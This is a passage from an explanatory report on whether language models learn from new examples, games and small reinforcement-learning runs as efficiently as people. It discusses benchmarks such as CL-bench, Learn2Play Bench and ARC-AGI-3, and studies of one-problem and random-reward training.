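They also fine-tuned a small, 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse translating into English (28.6 against 34.4). So learning in context wasn't clearly more sample-efficient than changing the weights of a model that could already translate other languages. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a cheap model from 2024, and newer ones may use explanations better.

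### New rules

Brenden Lake, who also worked on Minnow, studied a more artificial kind of language with Marco Baroni in 2023. In their puzzles, some invented words stand for colored circles and others for operations on them. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "dax fep" three red circles. Someone who works out that "fep" means "three times" can then interpret "lug fep" without having seen it before.

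Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on many thousands of these miniature languages, each with different meanings for its words, and then gave it a new one. It solved about 80 percent of the problems, as people did, and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. The result was important because it showed that a neural network can, with suitable practice, combine known parts in new ways as people do, which critics had long denied.

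The usual objection is that the practice resembled the test too closely. The same procedure generated the training and test languages, so the network only needed to learn how languages of that family work. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the network doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalization it hasn't practiced. The regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues have the same limit.

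The people in the study had practice too, from a lifetime of using language and solving puzzles. But their practice was much less like the test than the model's was, so they had to generalize further to reach the same score.

### Unfamiliar documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on material closer to what people learn from at work. Experts wrote 500 collections of unfamiliar information, averaging about 10,000 tokens, and 1,899 tasks based on them. One collection contains the legal system of a fictional country, including precedents. Others contain invented programming languages, new product manuals, or experimental data governed by a law the model has to work out. The experts invented material, altered real facts, and used obscure or very recent sources. Without the documents, the one model tested this way solved less than 1 percent of the tasks.

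With the documents, the ten models solved 17.2 percent on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1 percent. These were leading models in late 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

The models were better at applying rules than at discovering them. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent of tasks on legal and regulatory texts, which state their rules explicitly. The models solved an average of 11.8 percent of tasks that required finding patterns in data or working within a simulation. This matters for the dispute because discovering a rule from data is closer to what people usually mean by learning from examples.

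The scores understate how much the models learn. Tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If a model had a 92 percent chance of meeting each requirement and the chances were independent, it would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model could learn most of a document and still get a low score.

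One failure by Google's Gemini 3 Pro shows the difficulty. The model was working from a manual for controlling delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that wasn't in the manual. The model identified the command as missing and refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. It had plainly learned something from the manual, and it met two of the four requirements.

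Dou and colleagues found that more than half of each model's failed answers ignored relevant information in the documents, at least 60 percent misused some of it, and between 33 and 46 percent broke formatting instructions. An answer could have several of these faults, only some of which are failures to learn. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high helped little, increasing its score from 21.2 to 23.7 percent.

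Unclear tasks don't seem to be the main problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examines about 17,500 of the benchmark's specification items, which are roughly the conditions an answer has to satisfy. The researchers traced 95.5 percent of them to the task or the documents, and found only 0.4 percent that a model couldn't have derived from the documents. They also tried twelve existing methods for helping models use such material, and none did much better than putting all of it in the prompt.

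Tencent and Fudan University, which built *CL-bench*, have since released a companion test. It has 405 tasks based on messy everyday material, such as group conversations, scattered notes and records of someone's activities, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*. Besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, a secondhand summary, reports that GPT-5.5 had the best score of twelve models, 22.2 percent, and that the average was 14.5 percent. A person's private messages can't be in the pretraining data unless they have leaked, so this also tests learning from new material. But a model can fail a task because it overlooked a message in a long conversation, which isn't necessarily a failure to learn.

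A better benchmark would separate these failures. *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds charts, maps and images, divides its tasks into three levels: finding evidence in the material, applying new information from it, and learning new knowledge that the model must combine and transfer. A model that passes the first two levels but fails the third probably has trouble with learning itself. *CL-bench* also reports no human scores alongside its main results, so it can't show whether people would learn more from the same documents.

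### What counts as new learning?

To show that examples teach a model something new, a test must first rule out recall. The simplest check is to remove the examples and see whether the model fails. Models translated well without the examples in Reynolds and McDonell's prompts, but they do fail without them on the Kalamang and *CL-bench* tests. Minnow's small models could not have recalled the test words, because their training data excluded them. Llama 3's scores on real words are doubtful, because it may have seen those words in training.

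The model's answers must also depend on the content of the examples. If wrong examples work as well as right ones, the model is probably using them only to identify the task. Min and colleagues' random-label results don't meet this condition, but results showing that large models follow reversed labels do. The Kalamang results also meet it, since Gemini's scores fell sharply without the translated examples.

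A test of whether the model has learned something new should include cases it can't solve by copying the examples. All the studies of words, languages and rules include such cases to some extent. Lake and Baroni's puzzles are an especially clear test because the learner has to combine parts it has never seen together. The Kalamang translation test is less clear because much of the improvement comes from knowing more words.

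The hardest condition to meet is that the new task should differ from the training tasks in more than its details. Reversed labels don't meet it, because they only swap two categories the model already knows. Minnow's small models and Lake and Baroni's network really did learn new words and new miniature languages, but the range was narrow, because each test had the same form as thousands of training exercises.

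*CL-bench* comes closest to meeting all four conditions, with Kalamang next. Both let a model use prior knowledge, which is reasonable because people can't learn without it either. A model can use its knowledge of law to understand an invented legal system and still have to learn that system's rules from the prompt. GPT-5.1 learned enough from the prompts to solve nearly a quarter of *CL-bench*'s tasks, almost none of which a model could solve without the documents. Task location alone can't account for that result, although it remains a good explanation of why a few examples help so much with familiar tasks.

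## How do models compare with people given the same experience?

Researchers have compared models with people directly by giving both the same task and the same evidence, and the results vary enormously. In one study the best model scored less than a tenth of what a typical person did, while in another most of the models learned faster than the average participant. Much of the variation depends on how recent the model is, what software surrounds it, and which people it is compared with. All these studies keep the model's weights fixed, unlike studies that compare people with fine-tuned models.

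### Generalizing from one example

In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden set, and judges which other numbers belong to it. Someone who sees only 10 might accept 20 and 30 because they are multiples of ten, and 9 and 11 because they are close to 10. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people's answers with those of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on 255 sets of one to four examples. The human answers came from an earlier experiment, in which at least nine people judged each target number. The model judged every number from 1 to 100 ten times.

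The study compared both people and models with a program that applies Bayes' rule. The program's prior covers rules (even numbers, primes, multiples) and intervals (such as 20 to 30). It also assumes that the examples were picked at random from the hidden set, so a small set that contains the examples explains them better than a large one. For example, if the examples are 2 and 8, each had a one-in-six chance of being picked from the powers of two from 2 to 64, but only a one-in-50 chance from the even numbers up to 100. Together, the two examples favor the powers of two by about 69 to 1.

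On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), people's answers differed from the program's by 0.36 on average, and o1-mini's by 0.56. The gap between people and o1-mini was largest when there was only one example. When the only example was 10, 15 or 43, o1-mini accepted that number and almost nothing else, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that fitted a rule. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the program's as people's were. People's answers were about equally close however many examples they saw.

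Bazigaran and Sohn then altered the program to find out what the model was doing differently. One version had no prior and picked the set that made the examples most probable. When the only example is 43, that set contains only 43. This version fitted o1-mini best and people worst. So o1-mini seems to have had trouble with the prior over sensible sets, which is what should make one example enough.

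"43 and nothing else" isn't wrong, though, because the game has no correct answer after one example. The researchers chose their program because earlier work had shown that it predicts people well, so a player's distance from it partly measures how closely that player's preferences among number sets match people's. o1-mini generalized better than the other models they tried (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama 3), but none of the four is current, and Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models.

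### Finding a rule in other people's attempts

*Hero's Journey* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) is a set of text adventures with correct answers. The player reads accounts of earlier warriors, each of whom beat a guardian with a particular weapon. A hidden rule links the guardian's class and role to the weapon. For example, the class might determine the weapon's size and the role its color. A player who works this out can choose the right weapon for a combination of class and role that appears in none of the accounts. In other tasks, the rule determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to identify the rule, but they also include four that follow no pattern.

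A player who chooses wrongly can try again, but the score drops quickly. With five possible weapons, a correct choice on the first try scores 1, on the third 0.17, and on the fifth 0. This scoring separates players who have found the rule from players who go through the options one by one. The researchers also asked players to state the rule, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

The study tested seven people and six models. The table gives the average for each family of four tasks, calculated from the published task scores.

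| Player | Choosing a weapon | Stating the weapon rule | Finding an extra step | Stating the step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people scored 13 points higher than the best model on average across all eight tasks. Zheng and colleagues write that people consistently outperform all the models, but two of the models matched people at choosing weapons. People did much better than the models on the extra steps and at stating the rule. They also lost points for reasons unrelated to learning, such as mistyping a name or walking to the wrong place.

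GPT-5.4 mini performed the same when every meaningful name was replaced with a nonsense syllable. Qwen 3.5, a smaller model, did slightly better at choosing weapons when the names were nonsense. The rules are arbitrary by design, so knowing what a ranger is doesn't help and might mislead. The models' successes therefore don't come from knowledge about rangers and swords, which suggests that the models are really learning.

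Some of the successes are also suspicious. In the hardest weapon task, the class decides whether the role affects the weapon's size or its color. Two models did better on this task when they had too few accounts to work out the rule, and their scores tracked the odds that copying a weapon from the accounts would succeed. Some of the failures, though, weren't failures to learn. GPT-5.4 mini scored 27 points higher on the extra-step tasks when it only had to give the right steps without carrying them out.

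Zheng and colleagues had a very small sample of seven people, which they call indicative and not definitive. The models were also mostly small, and the researchers limited each reply to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and reasoning matters a great deal.

### Drawing conclusions and choosing evidence

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the effect of reasoning. In their game, one of four buttons flashes red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three flash red or green equally often. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then identifies the button that favors red. Each red flash multiplies the odds in favor of that button by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), and each green flash divides them by 5, so a single green outweighs two reds. The game hides up to three buttons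 each round, which forces the player to consider alternatives.

An ideal player would name the right button in 67.8 percent of games. The 46 people who finished all 100 of their games got about 61 percent right, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

A player can lose this game by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what the buttons showed. To separate the two, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the flashes it saw. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from badly chosen buttons by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose its buttons less well than people did. That difference was statistically significant in all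 but one of the 36 model settings.

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5, for example, pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52 percent chance of being the right one, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, that rose to 80 percent. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough for choosing buttons well, because one open model, gpt-oss-20b, used more tokens on choosing than on concluding, yet its choices improved less than its conclusions.

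Guiomar and colleagues' result suggests that ordinary few-shot tests overstate how well models learn, because someone else has already chosen the examples, while people usually have to find their own.

### Learning a game by playing it

For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules are deliberately perverse. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The player gets 5 attempts at each game, or 10 at the five hardest, and can use what it remembers from earlier attempts. Half the games stay the same every time. In the other half, the characters or layout change but the rules don't.

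Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, played the games, as did 21 to 30 college students per game. The models played through OpenCode, a coding tool that lets a model run programs and keep files. OpenCode is a harness, meaning software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model sees, what it can look up again and which tools it has. Li and colleagues also ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

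In the table, 100 is a reference score for excellent play, which in most games is the proven maximum. "Gain" is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three. "Slope" is the points gained per attempt, measured by fitting a straight line to the whole learning curve.

| Player | Average score | Best score | Slope | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 7.33 | 21.6 |
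| Top five people in each game | 47.1 | 75.1 | 4.62 | 17.1 |
| All participants | 31.2 | 43.6 | 2.72 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 61.0 | 80.1 | 5.22 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 56.1 | 76.2 | 5.88 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 51.1 | 72.5 | 6.30 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 | 5.13 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | 6.59 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 41.1 | 57.0 | 3.71 | 14.5 |
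| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 54.8 | 74.3 | 5.66 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 22.3 | 34.0 | 1.83 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues correctly emphasize that the top human players beat every model, but this comparison favors the people. The "best person" is a different student in each game, picked afterwards from more than 20 for having the highest score. A model's best score is averaged over three runs, so one lucky run has limited effect. Opus 5.5's best score was nearly twice the average participant's, and it improved nearly twice as fast. Of the eleven models, only GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash improved more slowly than the average participant.

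A high score could still reflect what a model knew beforehand. Li and colleagues ran Opus 5 in a bare setup that erased its memory after every attempt. Its best score was still 53.4, higher than that of the average student, who could remember earlier attempts. So a model's best score reflects its prior knowledge and reasoning more than its learning from one attempt to the next. The slope is better evidence of that learning. Without memory, Opus 5's slope was −1.08, which means it didn't improve. With the complete record of its earlier attempts in the same bare setup, its slope was 2.87, about the same as the average student's. In OpenCode it was 5.13.

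The models could also write programs, while the students were not allowed to use code or AI tools. In a game about predicting the outputs of an unfamiliar machine, Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's formula, then checked whether any other formula would fit. It scored 100 on two attempts in a row. The two best students at this game tested the machine 40 and 17 times in their first attempt and had almost stopped testing by the fourth. The records don't show why, and the students may have been confident, frustrated or bored. A model doesn't get bored in the same way, so part of its advantage may be persistence.

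The models' failures fit Guiomar and colleagues' finding about choosing evidence. After one combination failed in a game about combining gems, Opus 5 treated the whole class of combinations as useless and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. The best students varied their play more. Their action sequences were 54 percent alike on average from one attempt to the next, compared with 66 percent for Opus 5 with various memory systems. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the model. These figures come from only 39 drops among the students and leave out OpenCode and Claude Code, the harnesses in which Opus 5 learned best.

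Changing the characters or layout between attempts shows whether a player has learned a rule or just memorized what worked. In ten-attempt tests, Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51 when the details changed, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23, so a weaker model can look like a good learner when the details stay the same. In the office game, Opus 5 used what it had learned about earlier bosses to judge a new one, while Sonnet 5 started testing the new boss from scratch. In three attempts from one run of a game about feeding a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, even after the king had rejected dishes in that position.

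### When agents take notes but don't improve

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about models. They used Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from escaping. Each game has a bad strategy that tempts beginners. In Othello, the strategy is to flip as many discs as possible right away, which often leaves the player with few legal moves later. The researchers scored each move by how much better or worse it was than the tempting move, so they could detect learning in players who were still losing.

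The 32 people had reported no recent experience with their game, and each played it at least 11 times. Nearly all of them got better at the decisions that mattered most. In Othello, 10 of 11 players improved on positions where the best move was much better than the rest, and so did 11 of 12 in Four in a Row. All nine CircleCat players got better at cutting off escape routes. The median learning curves rose within the first ten games.

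Four language agents, which write notes to themselves after each game and read them before the next, played far more games. Their performance over 75 games was noisy, and they often lost what they had gained. One agent had noted that it should seal the gaps shared by several escape routes, but then let the cat reach the top edge. It made its notes longer and let the cat escape through the same cell in the next game. Another correctly noted in two successive Othello games that it needed to preserve its legal moves, but ran out of them both times and lost 12–24 and 11–25.

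Win rates hardly changed for people or agents. The median person won none of the first ten games of Four in a Row and one of the last ten, and showed no change in the other two games. Three of the agents won none of their first or last ten games. The fourth won one early game each of Four in a Row and CircleCat, but none at the end. People did learn a little, but most of that learning didn't show up in their win rates.

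Guo and colleagues don't name the language model behind the agents, so a reader can't tell whether the model or the note-taking is at fault. *Learn2Play Bench* suggests that the note-taking is partly to blame. It includes two of the same systems, EvoTest and ReasoningBank, which had slopes of 2.52 and 2.85 with Opus 5, about half the same model's slope in OpenCode. Li and colleagues give a plausible reason: a summary can turn one failure into a general prohibition, whereas a full record lets the model reconsider. One EvoTest run in the gem game scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, and by the last attempt its instructions ruled out whole classes of combinations because one had failed.

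### Games made for human eyes

Models do worst in video games. For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with human checks, to build simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes apiece, so every game had about ten human players. Seven models that accept images played all 100. Because models react slowly, the game paused after each second of play while the model looked at recent screenshots, updated its notes and chose its next moves.

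The best model reached 8.5 percent of the median human score. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly from one another. The models also took 12 to 18 times as long as people.

The 8.5 percent is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. Models scored less than 1 percent of the human median on 30 to 40 percent of the games, and typically 10 to 30 percent on the others. If a model scores 20 percent on 65 games and 1 percent on 35, its ordinary average is about 13 percent but its geometric mean is 7 percent. On a few easy games, models beat the median person. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

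*AI GameStore* provides little evidence about learning over time, because everyone played each game once. People can learn a lot in two minutes, but much of their advantage could come from having played similar games before, so we can't tell from the scores how much they learned. The models are also from 2025, and results on a similar test went out of date quickly.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and the score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. The human baseline comes from people who were also new to the game. At launch, the foundation divided the baseline number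 of actions by the number the model used, then squared the result. A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent.

This makes ARC-AGI-3 a direct measure of sample efficiency, with actions as the samples. Under that formula, a model that solved every level but always needed 41 percent more actions than the baseline would score 50 percent, so a score of 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved half the levels.

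According to the foundation's reports, the best model scored 0.5 percent at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. The foundation also published a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on the same day.

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so its 62.7 percent is the score to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to control what the model keeps from earlier in a long game. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation reported both scores and said it wasn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

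Which score matters depends on the question. A shared harness is fairer for comparing how well different companies' models learn. The 99.9 percent is relevant to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game in as few actions as a person, because people are also free to manage their own memories while they play. It suggests that Astra's difficulty in the Standard harness was mostly in keeping track of what it had seen. The scores don't show how much of the rise since March comes from better learning in general and how much from training on similar games.

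### Is it the same experience?

People and models may see the same screen but bring different prior knowledge to it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play two versions of a simple game. The rules and solution were the same, but the second version changed the graphics to make familiar objects unrecognizable. People finished the original in under 2 minutes but needed more than 20 for the altered version.

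Much of a person's speed at a new video game therefore comes from already knowing that ladders are for climbing and spikes are for avoiding. The Bayesian point about priors thus applies to people too. Games designed by people for people are full of such hints. *AI GameStore* contains only games of this kind, which is reasonable for a test of human-like intelligence but makes it a poor measure of learning speed alone.

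Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles use plain grids of colored squares instead of recognizable objects. The player sees a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) argues that even these puzzles reward human visual priors, because the rules involve features such as shapes, symmetry and movement, which people perceive at a glance. A language model that receives the grid as a string of numbers has to reconstruct those features. Li and colleagues similarly object that ARC-AGI-3 depends on visual ability, and they chose text for their own games.

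Tests in text, by contrast, favor language models because text is what they know best, and a coding harness gives them tools for calculating and taking notes that the students didn't have. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same tools, or none, and hide familiar cues from both. *Hero's Journey* comes close to this by using nonsense names. In its tests, the best models matched people on one kind of rule but fell well behind on the other.

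### How much depends on the setup?

The harness can matter more than the choice of model. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its best score on *Learn2Play Bench* by 17 points, twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash when both used the same harness. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points. Nobody has reported *Learn2Play* scores for Opus 5.5 or Astra in their own developers' harnesses. If switching to those harnesses raised their scores by 7 points, as it did for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 would pass the best student in each game and Astra would come within about a point.

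How recent a model is matters at least as much. The models tested in *AI GameStore* are slightly older than the ones that scored half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, so their 8.5 percent is a poor guide to how Astra would perform. o1-mini's failure to generalize from one number is a poor guide too. These were fair results for the models at the time, but they only weakly support the claim that models in general learn less from new experience than people do.

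The more recent studies support the narrower claim that models' remaining weakness is in deciding what to try. Good reasoning models draw conclusions about as well as people do from evidence that someone else has gathered. With a good harness and a handful of attempts at an unfamiliar text game, most of the strongest models now improve faster than the average college student, though not as fast as the best student in each game. But models choose less informative experiments, give up on a whole approach after one failure, and settle for a strategy that only partly works. This weakness matters little when the examples are supplied, and much more when learners have to find things out for themselves.

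These tests take a student hours at most, while people learn a job over months. The model and the student also have equal experience only from the moment the test begins, so a steep learning curve is evidence that the model needs little additional experience to adapt to a new task, but not that it needed little in total.

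## What do small reinforcement-learning runs show?

In those tests, the models' weights stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the weights, so what a model learns lasts. In 2025, researchers reported that an RLVR run on a single math problem doubled a small model's score on a standard test. Taken at face value, this means models can learn lasting skills from almost no data.

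### How RLVR works

RLVR repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to a problem. These are the rollouts, and they differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group.
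4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better rollouts more probable and the tokens in the worse ones less probable.

For step 3, most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives rollout i the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

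GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Once the probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, often 20 percent, the method stops pushing it further in that direction. Clipping keeps training stable and may also explain a strange result described below.

### One problem, two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

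An algebra problem worked almost as well. It gives the wind pressure on a sail at one speed and asks what speed would produce a different pressure. Before reinforcement learning, the model already gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58 percent of 128 attempts. When it failed, it usually went wrong only in the last step, a cube root. The answer key listed a slightly incorrect answer, 12.8.

"One example" refers only to the number of problems. Each training step used a batch of 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote 8 rollouts for each copy, which makes 1,024 attempts per step. The geometry run reached its best average score after 2,000 steps:

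128 × 8 × 2,000 = 2,048,000 attempts

A person making one attempt a minute for 16 hours a day would need almost six years to match that. The run on 1,209 problems peaked after 1,560 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts, so the run on a single problem took more attempts. Wang and colleagues say that their method saves no computation and may need more.

To find the problem, they first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during training. At 1,024 attempts per step, that adds another 512,000 attempts. The choice of problem didn't matter very much, though. Of the 14 problems they tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points.

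Most of the improvement came early. With the sail problem, the score reached 69.8 percent after 60 steps, or about 61,000 attempts, and the next 1,800 steps added only about four points. Before step 100, the model was already solving the training problem nearly every time. By step 1,860, its solutions to that problem had turned into gibberish in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in. Yet its answers to the test problems were still readable and improving slightly.

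### How much can a model learn from one attempt?

A pass-or-fail reward contains very little information. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information, 1 bit, when half the attempts succeed. When 1 in 100 succeeds, it carries only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. It also carries 0.08 bits when 99 in 100 succeed, which was roughly the success rate for most of the geometry run. If each reward carried a full bit in the first 100 steps and 0.08 bits after that, the two million rewards together carried at most about 260,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes. The model wrote up to 3,072 tokens for each reward.

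A few bits can still be enough to choose between two approaches the model already has, but they can't help a model that never succeeds. Even if it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a step of 1,024 attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing at least one success, and without one all the advantages are zero.

This makes RLVR depend on prior knowledge much more than learning from examples does. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, 13 good examples overcame odds of a million to one against the right rule. At the same odds, a learner that has to find the solution by chance needs about a million attempts to succeed once. Small runs can therefore work only where pretraining has already made success fairly likely.

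### Other models and other subjects

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models, using the sail problem. The table gives average scores on six math tests, in percent. The first row shows the geometry problem.

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
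| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

One problem matched the full set only on the model that the researchers had used to choose it. On the others it produced between 58 and 87 percent of the full set's improvement. Sixteen problems came closer, with 42.5 percent on the larger Qwen2.5-Math model. Llama, made by Meta, hardly improved with either. (All these scores come from whichever saved version of the model did best on the tests, which flatters every trained model a little.)

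In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one problem could improve a model in subjects other than math, an approach they call "polymath learning". They had strong models invent problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, and picked the one that seemed to require the most mathematical skills. The task is to calculate how many photons of violet light are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this problem alone and tested it across the sciences, engineering and other fields.

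Training on the single problem raised the model's average score from 6.4 to 30.8 percent. Training on 1,389 selected math problems gave 25.0 percent, and training on the MATH collection, which has about 8,000, gave 19.5 percent. The three runs scored about the same on math itself (38.3, 38.0 and 37.2 percent), so the single problem's advantage came entirely from other subjects. The single-problem run was shorter than the earlier ones, with about 287,000 attempts (128 × 16 × 140).

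Training on one DNA problem raised the model's biology score from 5 to 54 percent, although a single problem can't teach a model biology. Many of the test questions are multiple-choice, and guessing among ten options would score higher than 5 percent, so the untrained model was probably often failing to produce a usable answer. Putting one solved algebra problem in its prompt raised its average score to 19.4 percent, a gain more than half as large as the one from training.

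The problem's official answer, 2, also appears to be wrong. The bonds need 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons provide about 598.5, according to the problem's own figures, so the answer should be 3. Training on it still improved the model, as with the sail problem.

### Where does the improvement come from?

Much of the improvement comes from learning to finish an answer properly. The tests count an answer only if the model puts it in a box at the end, and untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did this for about 60 percent of MATH500 problems. It often repeated itself until it ran out of space. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the sail problem and rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, its score rose from 36.0 to 65.4 percent. Rewarding only the listed answer raised it to 72.8 percent. So about 80 percent of the improvement on MATH500, and about two-thirds on the six tests together, didn't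 require the model to learn which answers were right.

The model improved even without rewards. The training method includes a bonus for varied output, and 20 steps with that bonus alone raised the score to 63.4 percent. When the researchers replaced the listed answer with 929725, which the model never guessed, the score still reached 64.4 percent. When they used 4, a wrong answer that the model could guess, the score reached only 57.0 percent.

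A prompt can produce much of the same gain. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt instead of training on the problem. The larger Qwen2.5-Math model's score on MATH500 rose from 51.0 to 75.4 percent, close to the 79.2 percent it reached through training. The smaller model got 59.0 percent this way. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reinforcement learning improved a model's reasoning should show that it beats few-shot prompting, which needs no training. One-problem training does beat the prompt, but by only about four points on the larger model.

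### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards that had nothing to do with correctness. In one run, a coin flip decided every reward. In another, the model earned a reward only for matching an answer known to be wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of reward added on MATH500.

| Reward for | Improvement |
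|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues think this training brings out habits from pretraining. One habit they found is writing Python code while reasoning, though the model can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when it did this and 28.0 percent when it didn't. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to more than 90 percent.

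This habit accounts for only part of the gain. If the two accuracy figures stayed the same, increasing the habit's frequency from 65 to 90 percent would raise the overall score by about 8 points, not 21. The model must also have improved in other ways, for instance by finishing more of its answers.

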